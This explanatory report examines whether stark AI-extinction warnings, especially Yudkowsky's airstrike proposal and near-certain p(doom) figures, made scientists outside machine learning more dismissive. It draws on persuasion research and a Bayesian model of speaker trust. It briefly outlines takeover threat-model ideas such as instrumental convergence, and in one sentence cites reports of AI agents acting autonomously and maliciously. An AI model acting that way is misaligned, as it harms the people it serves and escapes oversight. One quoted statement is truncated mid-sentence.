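# Did extreme warnings of AI doom make outside scientists more dismissive?

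## What did the starkest warnings say?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For years, it was discussed mostly by internet futurists and a small number of researchers. It reached a much wider public in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, through warnings that differed greatly in tone. Some listed extinction among the dangers that governments should plan for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, wrote in TIME magazine that extinction was the obvious outcome, and that states should be ready to bomb data centres to prevent it.

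Even people who shared his fear disagreed about whether this helped. Some expected him to alienate anyone not already convinced, while others thought he had made the subject easier to raise. Outside scientists are working researchers in fields other than machine learning, such as physics, biology, psychology or economics. They are of particular interest here because they can weigh a technical argument without belonging to the field that produced it.

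The argument for taking extinction seriously starts with how modern AI systems are made. Engineers train them rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The result is a mass of numbers that nobody can read, so nobody can reliably check what goals a system has picked up. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, sets out three ideas about why this could be dangerous. "Orthogonality" is the idea that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a smarter system is not automatically kinder. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that a powerful system may harm people while pursuing almost any goal, for instance by taking resources they need. An "intelligence explosion" is a sudden jump in ability, which might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Sceptics dispute every step. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could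 kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, though Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### The TIME essay

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies these risks. His essay appeared on 29 March 2023, the same day as an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He predicted that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He granted that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation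 and new scientific insight. But he thought the necessary work could easily take thirty years or more, and he saw no sign that anyone would wait.

Yudkowsky's forecast led him to call for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considered an exception for systems that would work only on biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. Under his plan, companies would shut down their large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which they train big models. Governments would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and would lower that limit over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. They would also track every GPU sold and immediately make multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad.

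In the sentence that most people remember, he wrote that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He went further in the next paragraph, writing that diplomats should state openly that stopping AI from wiping out humanity matters more than preventing an all-out nuclear war, and that the nuclear powers in the alliance would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

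Yudkowsky added two sets of notes on Twitter over the next two days. On 30 March he answered people who had described the essay as a call for violence. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions or even war. He said he had stated these possible consequences openly so that honest opponents could argue that they were too severe. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, writing that he thinks some local planning laws are wrong but still does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them.

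Yudkowsky clarified the nuclear passage in his note of 31 March. He said that he had not proposed nuclear strikes and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me". The risk he had in mind was that if a coalition destroyed a nuclear power's data centre with conventional weapons, that country might retaliate with nuclear ones. He thought the coalition should be willing to strike anyway, and should announce this well in advance so that a country such as Russia would not build one in the belief that the others would back down.

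In the same note, Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory is doing something "extraordinary", because most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the states that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The parallel is imperfect, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Yudkowsky's proposal also covers countries that do. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan, and he expected everyone to die.

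The notes show that Yudkowsky was not proposing a nuclear first strike. His proposal still includes a pre-emptive attack on a state that has broken no agreement, at some risk of nuclear retaliation, and a scientist could read the whole essay carefully and still recoil from it. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a later statement of the same programme, emphasises supervision. The expensive chips that train and run large AIs would be kept in a limited number of data centres under international control.

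### What the headlines kept

Probably few people who heard about the proposal read the notes. Many learned of it second-hand from the technology press, and the essay even came up in a question at a White House press briefing. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is the harshest version considered here. Its headline is closer to the text than Yudkowsky's defenders might like, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But he was weighing nuclear war against the death of everyone, which the phrase "developing advanced AI" does not convey. The article also wrongly said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". It wrote that for him the question was when AI would kill humanity and no longer if, which omits his condition about present circumstances.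 Yet it quoted both the airstrike sentence and the nuclear passage in full, so a patient reader could have caught the error about nuclear threats.

Other outlets did better. The trade site Data Center Dynamics opened with the cap on computing power and the tracking of chip sales before mentioning the blowing up of rogue data centres. Futurism, a technology news site, summed up the plan in its own words as a shutdown "by any means necessary". It quoted the airstrike sentence accurately but cut the preceding call for multinational agreements, which left the reference to a country "outside the agreement" unexplained.

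Roose's summary, written two years later, is mostly fair. It says Yudkowsky would bomb data centres if rogue nations threatened to develop superhuman AI "in violation of international agreements". This slightly understates his position, which also covered countries that had never signed an agreement, the case Yudkowsky himself had singled out as the extraordinary one.

The airstrike proposal was real, but journalists tended to leave out its legal context. In the worst case, they reported the risk of receiving a nuclear strike as a threat to launch one. A handful of articles cannot show what most outside scientists read, but they do show that two scientists could both have "heard about the airstrikes" and had quite different proposals in mind.

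### Near-certainty in numbers

The TIME essay gives no percentage, but AI researchers often trade estimates of "p(doom)", a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's was 99.5% when Roose first met him. The magazine Arc gives the same number for him, and "above 95 percent" for Nate Soares, MIRI's president and his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has since lost patience with these estimates and told Roose, "Stop making up these numbers." Before the TIME essay, he had already called survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post that Lawfare quotes.

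Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher in AI safety and security, gives an even higher probability. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, the host introduces him as someone who puts it at 99.99% "and many more nines". Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely would take a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to work on the first try and then stay free of fatal bugs for a century or more while it kept changing. Even moderate risks compound over that long. If the chance of disaster in any one year is r, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred years is 1 − (1 − r)^100, which reaches 99.99% when r is about 9%. A listener who finds 99.99% absurd might not find 9% a year absurd, if he accepts the assumptions that the risk is constant and that the superintelligence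 exists from the start. When an interviewer for Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses* asked whether 99.99% was right, Yampolskiy answered, "Keep adding nines." He explained that he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each of them was grounds for adding another nine.

Most well-known people in the field give odds far below this. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, and Elon Musk at around 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton has also called such estimates gut feeling. The estimates are hard to compare, because some people use "doom" to mean only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control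 over society. They also cover different periods. Yampolskiy was answering a question about the next hundred years, whereas Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave odds of over 10% for human extinction within ten.

All of these people work in or around AI, so their estimates can't be used to infer what physicists or biologists believe. Scientists in other fields may also interpret the estimates differently. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab a 10% p(doom) can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty, while people outside take it as a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker quoted those odds before take-off. This is a journalist's interpretation and isn't based on any measurement, but it is a useful caution that even 10% may sound extreme to someone unused to such estimates.

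### The milder warnings of the same spring

A warning counts as extreme if it presents extinction as near-certain or calls for measures as drastic as military force. A reader may reject a probability of 99% as overconfident, and may reject an airstrike as immoral or reckless whatever the probability. Yudkowsky's essay was extreme in both ways, while Yampolskiy's probability estimate, a string of nines, was extreme only in its near-certainty.

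The open letter that Yudkowsky would not sign was milder. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter put the worst case as a question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", next to questions about propaganda and lost jobs. It now has 31,810 signatures. Like Yudkowsky, the institute wanted governments to track large pools of computing power. But its proposed pause was temporary and covered only the most powerful models, and the institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that other AI research could carry on.

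Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety issued a warning that demanded less but was blunter about its subject. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some outside scientists signed it too, according to the press release, which mentions physicists, economists, climate scientists and researchers who study pandemics. The TIME essay had therefore not driven all outside scientists away from the subject, but the list of signatories doesn't show how many stayed away because of it.

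In a preamble to the sentence, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion". They wanted to shift what is usually called the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in public without being dismissed as absurd. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the term that February. Data Center Dynamics reported that he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind to find funding when human-level AI was still "extremely outside the Overton Window".

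### Three kinds of harm

Critics of the stark warnings often say that they "backfire", which can mean at least three things. Suppose a biologist gives extinction by AI a 5% chance, then reads Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes. If the message lowers her estimate to 1%, that is belief backfire. If she stays at 5% but no longer trusts what Yudkowsky writes, that is credibility loss. If she then dismisses the Center for AI Safety's sentence because it seems to come from the same crowd, that is spillover, in which distrust of one speaker spreads to others who hold milder versions of the view.

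Someone can reject parts of an extreme warning and still take the risk seriously. Roose, a journalist rather than a scientist, is not persuaded by the more extreme parts of Yudkowsky's case and thinks there is essentially no chance of stopping AI by treaty. He still puts his own p(doom) at 5–10%, and he gives Yudkowsky and Soares some credit "for putting their cards on the table".

A scornful reply alone does not establish any of the three. The VICE article accused Yudkowsky of "inventing a monster", which looks like the reaction of a reader put off by his mention of airstrikes. But it also dismissed the AI systems of the day as mindless "stochastic parrots", and anyone who held that opinion would have doubted the danger even if he had never mentioned bombing. To tell whether a warning made someone more dismissive, one has to know what that person believed before hearing it, or what similar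 people believed after hearing a gentler one.

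## How could a warning make a scientist more sceptical?

Psychologists have often compared people given a frightening message with a similar group given a milder one or none. Almost all of the participants were students or members of the general public, and most of the messages were about health or climate change. None of the experiments covered here tested how outside scientists react to extreme warnings about AI. They are still useful because they separate reactions that people tend to lump together when they complain that a warning "puts people off".

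A scientist might doubt the danger because she hates the proposed remedy. She might find the death of everyone on Earth too unjust to believe, or too hopeless to think about. Or she might, without any bias, conclude that the speaker would have given the same warning whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal could provoke the first reaction, and a forecast of near-certain extinction could provoke the others.

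### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) used the idea to explain why Republicans in the United States were more sceptical of environmental science than Democrats. They suspected that many Republicans were really objecting to carbon taxes and regulation, the remedies usually proposed alongside the science. This is an easy mistake to make, but a problem is no less likely to exist because its remedy is unpleasant.

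In Campbell and Kay's best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same forecast, that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. Only the accompanying policy differed. When it was a tax on emissions or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology, 55% agreed. Democrats gave much the same answers either way. In another study, on crime, supporters of gun control likewise played down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

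A gap of 33 percentage points is very large for a change of a few sentences, and the researchers themselves wanted larger samples. Later work on climate messages gives reason to expect a smaller effect. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose team included Campbell and Kay, tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. In a registered report, a journal accepts the plan of a study before anyone knows the results, so disappointing results still get published. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. The study covered climate messages in general, so it does not refute solution aversion, but it makes a 33-point swing look more like chance than a typical result.

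If solution aversion occurs among scientists, the TIME essay should trigger it strongly, because bombing a foreign data centre is far harder to accept than a carbon tax. But a scientist in 2023 could accept that AI was dangerous without endorsing airstrikes, since the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement proposed no remedy.

Anger at the proposed airstrikes also does not show that solution aversion has occurred, because a chemist can find the proposal monstrous without changing her estimate of the danger. To detect the effect, a researcher would have to give two groups of scientists the same argument for the danger, end one version by proposing airstrikes and the other by proposing a register of AI chips, and then ask everyone how likely they think the danger is. Even a lower answer in the airstrike group would be ambiguous. Some scientists might reason that anyone who recommends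 bombing has poor judgement, and that his technical arguments therefore deserve less weight. That would be a loss of credibility rather than solution aversion, and it might be reasonable.

### Belief in a just world

Many people believe, at least vaguely, that the world is orderly and that people tend to get what they deserve. A catastrophe that kills children and other blameless people contradicts this belief. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) proposed that some people resolve the conflict by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real. If so, a more dire warning could produce more doubt, mainly among those who believe most firmly in a just world.

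The first of their two experiments used newspaper-style articles about global warming. One version ended with devastating consequences and the other with technologies that could reduce carbon emissions. According to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, readers of the hopeful version became more open to believing in global warming. Readers of the doomsday version became more sceptical, particularly if their answers to a questionnaire had shown a strong belief that the world is just.

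In the second experiment, the researchers tried to change the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how they asked 45 online volunteers to unscramble sentences. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The researchers then gave everyone a dire message about the climate. The volunteers whose sentences said that justice prevails ended up more sceptical than the others.

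This would be belief backfire in the strict sense. Extinction by AI also seems a good candidate for the effect, since it would kill everyone, including the innocent. But 45 people is a very small sample. By a standard calculation, a study that splits 45 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Effects that large are unusual in persuasion research, and when a small study does report one, chance has often inflated it.

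Willer and Feinberg evidently came to share this worry. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 participants in total. They also described the original finding in a way that changes its meaning. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when the problem seemed unsolvable and decreased it when the problem seemed solvable. On that description, the lack of a solution may have put people off more than the frightening content did.

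For outside scientists, this mechanism seems the weakest of those considered here. The original evidence is thin, and a biologist who studies epidemics or mass extinctions probably no longer believes that nature protects the innocent. That is a guess, though, and scientists may privately hold beliefs they would not defend in their work.

### Fear without a way out

Hopelessness is central to a larger body of research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by describing the harm that will follow if they don't act. The most influential account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and whether it could affect her. She ignores it if it seems trivial or remote, but if it seems serious, she then judges whether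 anything would work against it and whether she could do it herself.

People who think they can do something about a danger tend to act on it, by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. Those who think they can't may try to relieve their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or turning on the person who raised it. Yudkowsky's essay seems very likely to provoke this second response. He warned of human extinction and proposed a remedy that only governments could carry out, though he did not expect any of them to do so. Even a biologist who believed every word could have done little about it.

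The strong version of the prediction is that fear without a remedy backfires, leaving people further from the recommended position than if they had heard nothing. The weak version is that it only persuades less. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested both by pooling 248 samples from 127 articles, with a total of 27,372 participants. It measured effects as *d*, the difference in standard deviations between the group that saw the more frightening message and the comparison group. A positive *d* means that fear moved people towards what the message recommended.

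The average effect was 0.29, which means that a typical person in the frightened group ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group. The average effect was 0.43 for messages that assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 for messages without either assurance. Assurance therefore went with a larger effect, but frightening messages were still persuasive on average without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no category of message, behaviour or audience in which fear reliably backfired.

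They also asked whether a message can be too frightening. Only 21 samples allowed a proper comparison between high and moderate fear, and the difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). They concluded that extra fear stops helping beyond some point but does no harm. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate loss or a moderate gain. This uncertainty matters because comparing Yudkowsky's essay with a milder warning means comparing high fear with moderate fear, whereas most of the database compares more fear with little or none.

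*Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and measured people's actual behaviour. Only six studies qualified. In those, raising the threat changed behaviour only when people also had an effective remedy, with an effect of 0.31. The two analyses therefore differ on whether a frightening message without an effective remedy does a little good or none.

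Neither analysis closely matches the case of a scientist reading about AI. Most of the messages in the larger one concerned health, and the researchers measured their effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A smoker who hears about lung cancer does not usually doubt that it exists, but a scientist may doubt whether the threat from AI is real. Results also differed between samples by much more than chance would produce, so some audiences may react badly even though none of the categories the researchers examined did so as a whole.

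This research largely leaves out the speaker too. Tannenbaum and colleagues thought that who delivers a frightening message should matter, but found too few studies to test it. In one experiment in their database, by Fukada in 1975, a message urged women to get tested for syphilis. Without reassurance about the remedy, the effect was 0.58 when the source was credible and −0.19 when its credibility was low. With reassurance, the effects were 0.89 and 0.31. Each comparison included only 76 women, so the true effect behind the −0.19 could easily be zero, and another small experiment in the same database found no advantage for the credible source. Still, if Fukada's pattern holds, a warning could fail because of who gives it, even when its content would have worked.

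### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which tested eleven climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of the eleven or, in the control group, a passage from a literary text. One message, which the researchers called "doom and gloom", was about the consequences of climate change. The researchers directly measured belief in climate change, as well as support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-screening task that paid for real trees.

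Of the eleven messages, the gloomy one most increased willingness to share climate information, by 12.1%, and it did so even among people who did not generally believe in climate change. But it reduced the number of trees that people earned. The study's design may explain part of that reduction, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, leaving impatient participants with less time for the task. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggested that vivid accounts of disaster may make one person's effort seem pointless, which is close to what Witte's model predicts.

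On average, none of the eleven messages made people believe less in climate change. But the gloomy one seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief ranged from very low to moderate (about 65 out of 100). Outside scientists who give AI extinction a few per cent are probably more like these doubters than like the average participant, whose belief was above 85. The result for doubters is less certain than the averages because the researchers did not measure anyone's belief before the message and had to estimate it with a statistical model.

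This harm differs from belief backfire, because a doubter may believe in the problem as much as before and still become less willing to support action on it. The same message also made people more willing to share information, so the number of people who share a warning is a poor guide to how many it has persuaded. A scientist could forward the TIME essay to many colleagues and still be less inclined to support a treaty than before she read it.

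Informed guesses about such effects are also unreliable. In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict the effects of some of the messages in the United States. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on behaviour. This is a reason for some suspicion of confident claims that talk of doom must backfire, or that it must make people take the danger seriously.

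### What became of the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, did much to popularise the idea that evidence can strengthen the belief it contradicts. They gave undergraduates mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and added a correction to some copies. One article suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Conservatives who read the correction were more convinced that the weapons had existed than conservatives who did not. The result became known far beyond political science, and many people took it as a general law that arguing with someone only makes him hold his view more firmly.

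Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports their five experiments, with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues. They chose issues on which backfire seemed likely, but found no correction that triggered it. On average, people moved towards the facts, including people with a political reason to resist them.

Nyhan largely accepted the new evidence. In a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he wrote that backfire effects are rare and cannot explain why false beliefs last so long. Corrections usually work a little, but their effect fades, and politicians and the media keep repeating the original claim.

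Recent work on climate change is consistent with this. *Reply to Loh and Ren* (Sinclair, 2025) reported follow-up studies of messages meant to motivate climate action, using nationally representative samples that included climate change deniers. Some of the messages worked again, and the researchers observed no backfire.

So if one extreme warning about AI directly caused an outside scientist to lower her estimate of the danger, she would be an exception to what most of these experiments found. One important difference is that nobody can look up whether a future superintelligence will kill everyone, the way they can look up whether inspectors found weapons in Iraq. People can dismiss a forecast more freely than a fact, and they have more reason to judge it by who makes it.

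The correction experiments mainly measured whether people believed the fact. They can therefore show that corrections rarely backfire by weakening that belief, but they don't settle whether people think less of the speaker. A scientist could believe slightly more in the danger after a warning and trust the speaker much less.

### Losing trust without any bias

That combination can follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It does not require fear, ideology or any other distortion. The numbers in the following example are invented.

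Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger from AI is real. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the speaker is careful and a 70% chance that he is an alarmist. A careful speaker would issue the warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. An alarmist would always issue it. She also assumes that the speaker is equally likely to be careful whether or not the danger is real.

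We can represent her starting opinion as 100,000 possible worlds. The speaker is careful in 30,000 of them, and the danger is real in 1,500 of those 30,000 (5%). The table shows how many worlds of each kind remain possible after she hears the warning once and after she hears it a second time.

| Kind of world | Before | After one warning | After two warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful speaker, real danger | 1,500 | 1,200 | 960 |
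| Careful speaker, no danger | 28,500 | 1,425 | 71 |
| Alarmist, real danger | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Alarmist, no danger | 66,500 | 66,500 | 66,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 72,625 | 71,031 |

After one warning, the danger is real in 1,200 + 3,500 = 4,700 of the 72,625 remaining worlds, or about 6.5%. The speaker is careful in 1,200 + 1,425 = 2,625 of them, or about 3.6%. The scientist now takes the danger a little more seriously, but she has almost stopped trusting the speaker. Her trust falls because careful speakers rarely issue such warnings when the danger is improbable, and she started out thinking it was.

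After the second warning, the danger is real in 960 + 3,500 = 4,460 of 71,031 worlds, or about 6.3%, and her trust in the speaker is down to about 1.5%. The second warning has reversed part of the rise in her estimate of the danger that followed the first. Her estimate had risen because the speaker might have been a careful person describing a real danger. The repetition makes that less likely, because a careful person had a 20% chance of not repeating himself, while an alarmist was certain to do so.

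The second step depends on the debatable assumption that a careful speaker re-examines the question each time and might reach a different answer. If he is only repeating an earlier conclusion, she learns nothing new from the repetition, and the figures stay at 6.5% and 3.6%.

Her initial trust matters most. A warning that gives a stranger almost no evidence can be strong evidence to someone who already trusts the speaker. If she had started out 90% confident that he was careful, one warning would have raised her estimate of the danger to about 23%, although her trust would still have dropped to 44%.

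In this version of the model, repeated warnings can cancel the rise in her estimate but can't cause belief backfire by pushing it below her original 5%, because an alarmist's warning is no evidence either way. Her estimate can fall below 5% if that figure rested partly on the speaker's own reputation. Suppose she would put the danger at 12% if he were careful and 2% if he were an alarmist, which still averages out at 5%. One warning then raises her estimate to about 5.8%, a second lowers it to 5.1%, and a third lowers it to 4.5%, so she ends up believing in the danger less than when she started, without having made a mistake. This seems the most likely way for repeated warnings to make a reasonable person more dismissive, and an experiment that delivers a single message cannot detect it.

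Suppose the speaker instead says that extinction is almost certain. A careful speaker would say this in only 10% of dangerous worlds and 0.5% of safe ones, while an alarmist would always say it. From a careful speaker, the claim would be slightly better evidence than the ordinary warning, because he is 20 times as likely to make it in a dangerous world as in a safe one, compared with 16 times for the ordinary warning. But the claim raises the scientist's estimate of the danger only from 5% to 5.2%, and her trust that he is careful falls to 0.4%, because alarmists make the claim so much more often. These numbers are invented, so it would take experiments to find out whether real audiences lose trust in confident speakers this way.

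The model also measures spillover from one speaker to another. Suppose a second person issues the ordinary warning after the first. If the scientist judges him separately and gives him his own 30% chance of being careful, her estimate of the danger rises to about 8.3%. If she assumes that the two belong to the same crowd, and so are either both careful or both alarmist, her estimate ends at 6.3%, the same as if the first man had given both warnings. So a milder speaker has good reason to show that he reached his view independently.

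### From the public to scientists

How much of this applies to outside scientists depends on how closely they resemble the public when they read about AI. A marine biologist does in some ways. She has no special knowledge of how neural networks acquire goals, she has political opinions, and she probably learned about the airstrikes from the same headlines as everyone else. Her training doesn't guarantee that she will judge the danger separately from how much she dislikes the proposed remedy.

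A scientist differs from the general public in other ways. She can follow a technical argument if she makes the effort, she is used to asking how someone could know what he claims, and her colleagues judge her partly by which claims she takes seriously. These differences could protect her from the emotional mechanisms but make her harsher towards a speaker who seems overconfident. If so, studies of the public would overestimate the risk of belief backfire among scientists and underestimate the risk of credibility loss. This argument is plausible, but it rests on assumptions about how scientists think, not on measurements of them.

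The fear-appeal research is little help in deciding. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 145 were of university students. The average effect in those samples was 0.34, compared with 0.14 in samples of the general population. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that educated people respond more strongly to fear. Students are also a poor substitute for mid-career researchers, and Tannenbaum and colleagues noted that few studies had examined whether education, age or personality makes a difference.

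These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of scientists' reactions than to their size. It would be surprising if warnings that rarely backfire among climate change deniers regularly backfired among chemists. But it would be rash to apply a figure such as 0.21, which comes from studies of seat belts and smoking, to a physicist reading about extinction. Most of the experiments also delivered one short message and measured the reaction soon afterwards, while scientists heard about AI doom for years, from several people, often through journalists who disliked those people. The Bayesian example predicts that the second and third warnings do the damage, and laboratory studies of persuasion provide the least evidence about those.

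## How did scientists respond to the extinction warnings of 2023?

Many scientists commented on AI extinction in the spring and summer of 2023, and some were scathing. Their scorn is weak evidence of how the warnings affected them, because some had been just as scornful for years. Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard, has the fullest record of comments on AI risk among outside scientists from both before and after the TIME essay.

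### Steven Pinker before and after

Pinker had made his case five years before the 2023 warnings. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he traced the fear of AI to two mistakes. The first is confusing intelligence with motivation. Natural selection gave humans both intelligence and a drive to dominate their rivals, he argued, but engineers can design an intelligent system without that drive. He compared the fear to worrying that jets, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. The second mistake is imagining that intelligence can solve any problem. He argued that a real system has to learn about the world gradually by testing its ideas, and that a faster algorithm can't skip that work.

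Pinker also rejected the story in which a literal-minded AI, told to make paper clips, uses our bodies as raw material. He thought the story refuted itself, because its designers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but give it control of the universe untested, and the machine can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. This is a good argument against careless versions of the story but a weaker one against instrumental convergence. A system could understand what people want and still pursue something else if its training had given it a different goal.

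Pinker also thought that talk of doom did harm. In another adaptation of the book, for The Globe and Mail, he argued that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, citing the imaginary "missile gap" that fed the nuclear arms race and the weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. He thought exotic scenarios would use up worry that people needed for climate change and nuclear war. His greatest concern was that people who believe humanity is finished may stop trying to save it. He likened the fear of AI to the Y2K bug, the computer fault that experts expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He was therefore already accusing the field of scaremongering when its best-known institutions were research institutes, before anyone discussed airstrikes in TIME.

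By February 2023 ChatGPT had impressed Steven Pinker, but it had not made him more worried about extinction. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he called it an "alien intelligence" capable of astonishing feats. In a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, he called discussions of the existential threat "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology" and other sources of knowledge. He complained that participants start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until they are far beyond anything plausible. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted this in March, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). TIME did not publish Yudkowsky's essay until 29 March, so Pinker probably wrote his harshest passage before it appeared.

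In a long Quillette interview that December, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), Pinker again separated intelligence from the desire to dominate and described a machine that improves itself to omnipotence as a fantasy. He did not mention the airstrikes, but he called "AI doomerism" a bad turn for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He still endorsed the movement's founding principle.

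He did change his mind about other things. He admitted that language models had mastered grammar in a way he would have thought unlikely, and said new data had made him take social media's harm to teenagers more seriously. But his view of AI extinction was much the same as in 2018. His estimate of the danger was already so low that the TIME essay could hardly have reduced it.

### Other outside scientists

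Cowen introduced Pinker's passage by writing that it was harsh, "but my view is not far from his". He also seems to have taken Yudkowsky's decision to speak so openly in the TIME essay as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent. If so, Yudkowsky lost credibility with Cowen because of how he delivered the warning. But Cowen already doubted the danger, or came to doubt it in the same few weeks, so his case does not show a believer turning into a sceptic.

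Another economist, Blair Fix, objected even to the milder warnings. In *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023), he called the open letters from technology leaders "scaremongering" and "nonsense", including the one-sentence May statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that stories of machines conquering humanity make no sense in evolutionary terms, because what matters in evolution is competence, and intelligence is only something that humans like to talk about. This disagreement is substantive, and softer wording would not have removed it.

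Other outside scientists reject the picture of AI on which the warnings depend. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, discussed her view in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. She sees today's AI as a technology for passing on what people already know, more like a very sophisticated library than a mind. Someone who holds this view has little reason to fear that AI will acquire goals of its own, even when the warning is mildly worded.

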